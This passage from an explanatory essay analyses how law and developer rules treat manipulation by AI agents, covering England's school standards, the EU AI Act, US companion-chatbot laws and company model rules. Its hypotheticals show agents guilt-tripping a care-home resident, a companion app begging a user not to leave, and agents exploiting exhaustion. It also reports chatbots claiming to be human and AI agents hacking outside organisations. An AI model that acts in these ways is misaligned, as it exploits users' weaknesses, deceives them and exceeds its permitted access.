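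England has the most specific guidance. *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for schools and colleges, states that products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies", including flattery, pressure to conform, using guilt or fear to motivate, and threats of loss. This would rule out the replies that use guilt, empty praise and the streak, but small, transparent rewards such as a completion badge are allowed. Products also should not change how they respond when a learner tries to end a conversation. They should set time limits and encourage breaks, so with a younger student the agent might have to end the session itself.

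Taken literally, a ban on all persuasive strategies would also forbid a teaching agent from giving a student an accurate reason to keep studying. The examples suggest that the standards are aimed at manipulation, but a cautious company might remove all encouragement.

The standards also conflict with what the university students and lecturers wanted. Under the standards, products for learners should not imply that they have emotions or an identity, and should generally avoid phrases such as "I think", which would rule out the friendly study buddy. Teachers should also receive reports on how long each learner uses the product and how personal the conversations become, whereas the university students wanted to keep lecturers out. Age justifies much of this difference, since schools have a duty to protect children. It is harder to explain why the protection and monitoring should both end over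 the summer between college and university.

International guidance is more general. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education recommends a minimum age of 13 for talking to such systems independently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) warn teachers about over-reliance and note that general-purpose AI may lack safeguards for education. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and their warning about over-reliance is too general to settle whether an agent may mention a student's streak.

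### Emotions that schools may not read

The EU's AI Act is stricter about one kind of user-knowledge. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or the way someone types. A university may not use a camera to infer whether students are interested or anxious, but the ban does not cover an agent that infers a student is upset from the words "I can't do this any more".

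The exceptions are narrow. According to the European Commission, a therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health. An institution may use emotion recognition to help a student with autism, for example, but not to measure students' motivation or general wellbeing, or to detect burnout or depression.

The ban also depends on whether a school requires students to use the system. In the European Commission's example, a person may use an emotion-reading app to learn a language at home, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. By this reasoning, a student could buy an emotion-reading study robot for herself, but her university could not require her to use one. It is less clear whether the university could lend robots to students who want them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Dutch data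 protection authority applies the ban to distance learning too, so studying at home would not by itself be an exemption.

Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that their tutoring robot could use emotion recognition to assess a student's stress and motivation if she consents. In the EU, her consent would not be enough if a university required her to use the robot and it inferred her emotions from her face or voice.

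The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the ban remains. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two additions to the list of prohibited practices, effective 2 December 2026. Emotion recognition that the Act permits, such as in the student's own robot, counts as high-risk. The duties for such systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

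The Act justifies the ban partly by the unreliability of emotion recognition and partly by the power that schools and employers have over people. The second reason seems stronger. Accurate emotion recognition would remove the first, but it would also make an agent better at manipulating a student, because the agent could tell exactly when her resolve was weakest.

The ban removes only one source of this knowledge, since a student may still type that she is panicking. It also does not cover physical states such as tiredness. On the night before the exam, a university's agent could therefore use a camera to notice that the student is exhausted. It could then suggest that she go to bed, or time its request for another set to when she is least able to refuse.

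## Where do laws and AI developers draw the line?

The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is likely to, whereas the same article bans inferring students' emotions whether or not the system harms anyone. Much of what philosophers call manipulation therefore remains legal under the Act, but developers' own rules for their models cover some of it.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

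Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, both to companies that sell AI systems and to organisations that use them. A system breaks it only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- They appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
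- This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two kinds. The addition matters for conversational agents because they influence people mostly through words that people can plainly hear or read.

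The European Commission has published guidelines on how it understands each condition. They are not binding, and in its 2025 announcement the Commission left the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

The guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as ones designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, such as messages tailored to someone's weaknesses. The ban covers techniques that a person notices but cannot resist, as well as hidden ones. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission also includes manipulation that nobody intended but that a model picks up in training. The companion chatbot that nobody told to flatter could therefore meet this condition. A company has a defence if it had taken suitable precautions and the behaviour was merely incidental.

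Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The Commission is lenient about hallucinations if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, but not if the system is designed for a sensitive field such as health or education. The invented stroke figure could therefore count as deceptive even though nobody intended it.

The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect her behaviour. A resident who doesn't know that the robot is using her conformity score isn't making an informed decision. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they may consider one individual's reaction when the system has tailored its influence to her. This is sensible because the robot may have chosen a remark about the neighbours that would affect this resident,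 even though the average resident might ignore it.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not enough.

### Age, disability and hardship

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The prohibition again requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

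The short list of vulnerabilities does not include a tendency to conform. The Commission also excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). Being 85 doesn't seem to be enough either. The robot would have to exploit a weakness caused by the resident's age, such as a failing memory. If her mind is clear and she has always gone along with the group, this provision probably doesn't protect her from the remark about her neighbours.

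### Lawful persuasion and medical treatment

The Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to weigh what she hears and refuse. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is covert "in most cases" and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can make even strange techniques acceptable, such as subliminal cues in a language-learning program that is open about them and whose user freely agrees.

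The prohibitions also allow lawful medical treatment. The Commission's example is the use of subliminal techniques to treat a mental illness or in physical rehabilitation, in line with medical standards and with the explicit consent of the patient or her legal representative. This probably doesn't cover the care home robot's guilt trip, even though physiotherapy is a form of rehabilitation. The resident agreed to exercises, not to emotional pressure, and professional standards are unlikely to recommend making patients feel guilty.

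The Commission's guidelines also describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They place it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The example doesn't mention consent, so Article 5 apparently allows a company to influence smokers without their noticing, as long as the influence is good for them. Tarsney's objection to benign manipulation applies, since the company would be the first to decide what is good for people.

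### The robot and the companion app

Suppose the care-home robot tells the resident, "The staff will feel so let down if you don't come." Suppose also that a man says good night to a companion app, and it replies, "Please don't leave me alone tonight." Replies like the app's were common in De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps. The table applies the AI Act's conditions to both examples, which no court has ruled on.

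| Condition | Physiotherapy robot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Arguably manipulative | Manipulative, and deceptive if he believes it is lonely |
| Objective or effect | Its objective is to get her to go | He stays longer, whether or not anyone designed the plea |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful after one remark | Doubtful for most users, likelier for a dependent one |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Unlikely in one evening, possible over months |
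| Listed vulnerability | Only if the robot exploits a weakness due to age | Not loneliness, but childhood counts |

The robot's remark is probably lawful under Article 5. The nearest example in the Commission's guidelines is a robot that forces older people into activities and seriously damages their mental health. One guilt trip is much less serious, but a resident who hears one every morning might come to dread the robot and become depressed.

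Another example is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack. It would break the law even if its provider never intended the harm. So the legality of the robot's remark depends partly on the likely harm. The same words and pressure that were legal on Monday could be illegal on Tuesday if the resident now has chest pains and the care home could have foreseen the danger.

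The Commission gives two examples of companion apps, one on each side of the line. An app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, may cause significant harm. An app that is human-like and engaging is not covered if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. An app that pleads with users every time they say goodbye falls somewhere between the two. To act against it, a regulator would need evidence of how months of pleading affect people, but De Freitas's experiments measured what people did after saying goodbye.

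Both replies would still be manipulative on several of the philosophers' accounts. The Commission accepts that manipulative systems can fall outside the ban for lack of significant harm, but points out that other EU laws apply to them. The resident's daughter might therefore have more success using data protection law to ask what legal basis the care home has for giving the robot her mother's conformity score.

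### Enforcement and proposed laws

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. National authorities enforce the prohibitions, and anyone affected can complain.

There is little sign that regulators have used the manipulation ban. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. If this was the first test of the rules, no manipulation case can have got far.

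The 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, but left the wording on manipulation unchanged. In its 2 December press release, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission described its new draft guidelines as complementing the existing ones. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes. They include designing chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, but the resident and the man with the companion app already know this.

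Two proposed laws would rely less on proof of significant harm. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider is supposed to predict such dependency, since a child can return to a companion and find comfort in it without obvious harm.

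The proposal would also control what an agent knows, much as Vonschallen and colleagues suggest. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations. Roeingh points out that memory can also protect a child, for example one who mentioned suicidal thoughts the evening before, and the proposal makes an exception for safety.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026 and not yet law, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would ban "dark patterns", which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes as design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. False claims that a product has almost sold out are one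 example. It is less certain whether the Act would protect people who deal with AI agents, which *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists among the questions that still need examination.

### Companion chatbots in the United States

American states have mostly regulated companion chatbots by requiring disclosure and safety measures. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

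California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a suicide-prevention procedure. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and must remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, so they don't have to wait for a regulator, as Jordan Mills (2026) observes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

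Neither law directly prohibits a companion from begging an adult to stay. An early draft of SB 243 came closer by requiring operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement. Washington's HB 2225, written in 2026 and not yet in force, addresses the problem more directly for minors. It treats simulated loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave as a manipulative way of prolonging engagement.

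Even disclosure can be unreliable in practice. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes two Character.ai chatbots that claimed to be human when she asked them in November 2026, though one was playing Oscar Wilde, so few people would have believed it. A user who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a human deserves a true answer, even though a notice elsewhere on the screen may satisfy the law.

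AI companion companies have so far faced consequences mainly under other laws. Jordan Mills lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million fine on the companion app Replika under EU data protection law.

### What developers forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules that bear on manipulation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules describe how a model should behave in conversation, while Google DeepMind's concern how dangerous a model may become before the company has to act.

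Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The robot's remark about the neighbours fails this test if the robot would not want to tell the listener that it chose the remark because their file describes them as a conformist.

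Under the constitution, operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may give it a persona or restrict its topics, but may not turn it against users, for example through false urgency or threats. This rule may not cover an operator who wants to manipulate a user for her own good, but the general rule against exploiting weaknesses seems to forbid that too, since it makes no exception for good results. For emotional reliance, the constitution uses a different test, which is whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is close to Tarsney's idea, although Claude has to guess the answer during the conversation.

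The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis. The last two would cover a robot that mentions the benefits of a session but conceals the soreness. The assistant also should not encourage users to become isolated or rely on it emotionally, which counts against the pleading companion.

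The phrase "of its own" leaves a gap, because a robot told by a care home to get residents to physiotherapy is following the care home's agenda. Other rules partly fill this gap. In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and its usage policies forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. But these rules don't define manipulation, so an operator who considers guilt ordinary encouragement could read them and keep using it.

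Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The framework accounts for people who might misuse a model, but it doesn't specify which replies are acceptable for a particular operator, which the company leaves to its terms of use.

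The framework is narrower than the definition that the company's researchers use in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which includes process harm.

The table compares what each rule turns on and what it would probably mean for the guilt reply.

| Rule | What the test turns on | Guilt reply to the resident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Technique, effect on the decision, and significant harm | Probably lawful |
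| Claude's constitution | Technique and openness, with user endorsement for reliance | Probably forbidden |
| Model Spec | Whose agenda the assistant serves, and what it hides | Unclear if the care home set the goal |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Capability to cause severe harm | Far below the threshold |

None of these tests requires proof that a human intended to manipulate, so they avoid the difficulties philosophers have with machine intentions. They also don't require anyone to ask the resident afterwards whether she minded. Companies train models to follow written rules about how to behave, but the training is imperfect, so a care home would still need to read some transcripts.

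### Should manipulation have to cause harm?

There is a good argument for requiring harm in a law with fines this large. Philosophers disagree about which replies are manipulative, and so did the people and software that labelled replies in the DeepMind experiments. If companies risked 7% of their turnover over a disputed compliment, they might remove all warmth from their products. A harm requirement helps regulators focus on the cases that matter most, and it is easier to establish that someone had a heart attack than that a reply bypassed their judgement. It also allows the vague or untrue answers that may be the kindest thing to say to someone with dementia.

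The argument against requiring harm is partly moral. If Renzo is right, a robot that tricks the resident into a beneficial session still wrongs her, and a law that prohibits only harmful manipulation would not cover that wrong.

There are also practical objections. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that before releasing a model, a company can reliably observe the model's behavior but not yet its effects on people. Evidence of psychological harm may take years to appear, and by then the company can attribute the harm to other events in the person's life. The Commission accepts that a provider is not responsible for outside causes of depression that it could not have foreseen.

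Small harms can also add up. Suppose a companion app has ten million users and keeps each of them up ten extra minutes a night by pleading with them to stay. Together they lose about 1.7 million hours a night, but hardly any of them suffers significant harm. The Commission considers how many people are affected when it assesses harm, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant, so this app would probably escape the ban.

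The harm requirement therefore seems reasonable for the AI Act's heaviest penalties, but a poor model for everyone else's rules. A rule against a technique is easier to justify when the setting is narrow and a mistake does little damage. England's standards for AI products in schools forbid guilt and flattery whether or not a pupil is harmed. A care home can do the same for its robot. If the rule proves too strict, residents miss a few sessions and someone has to rewrite a prompt.
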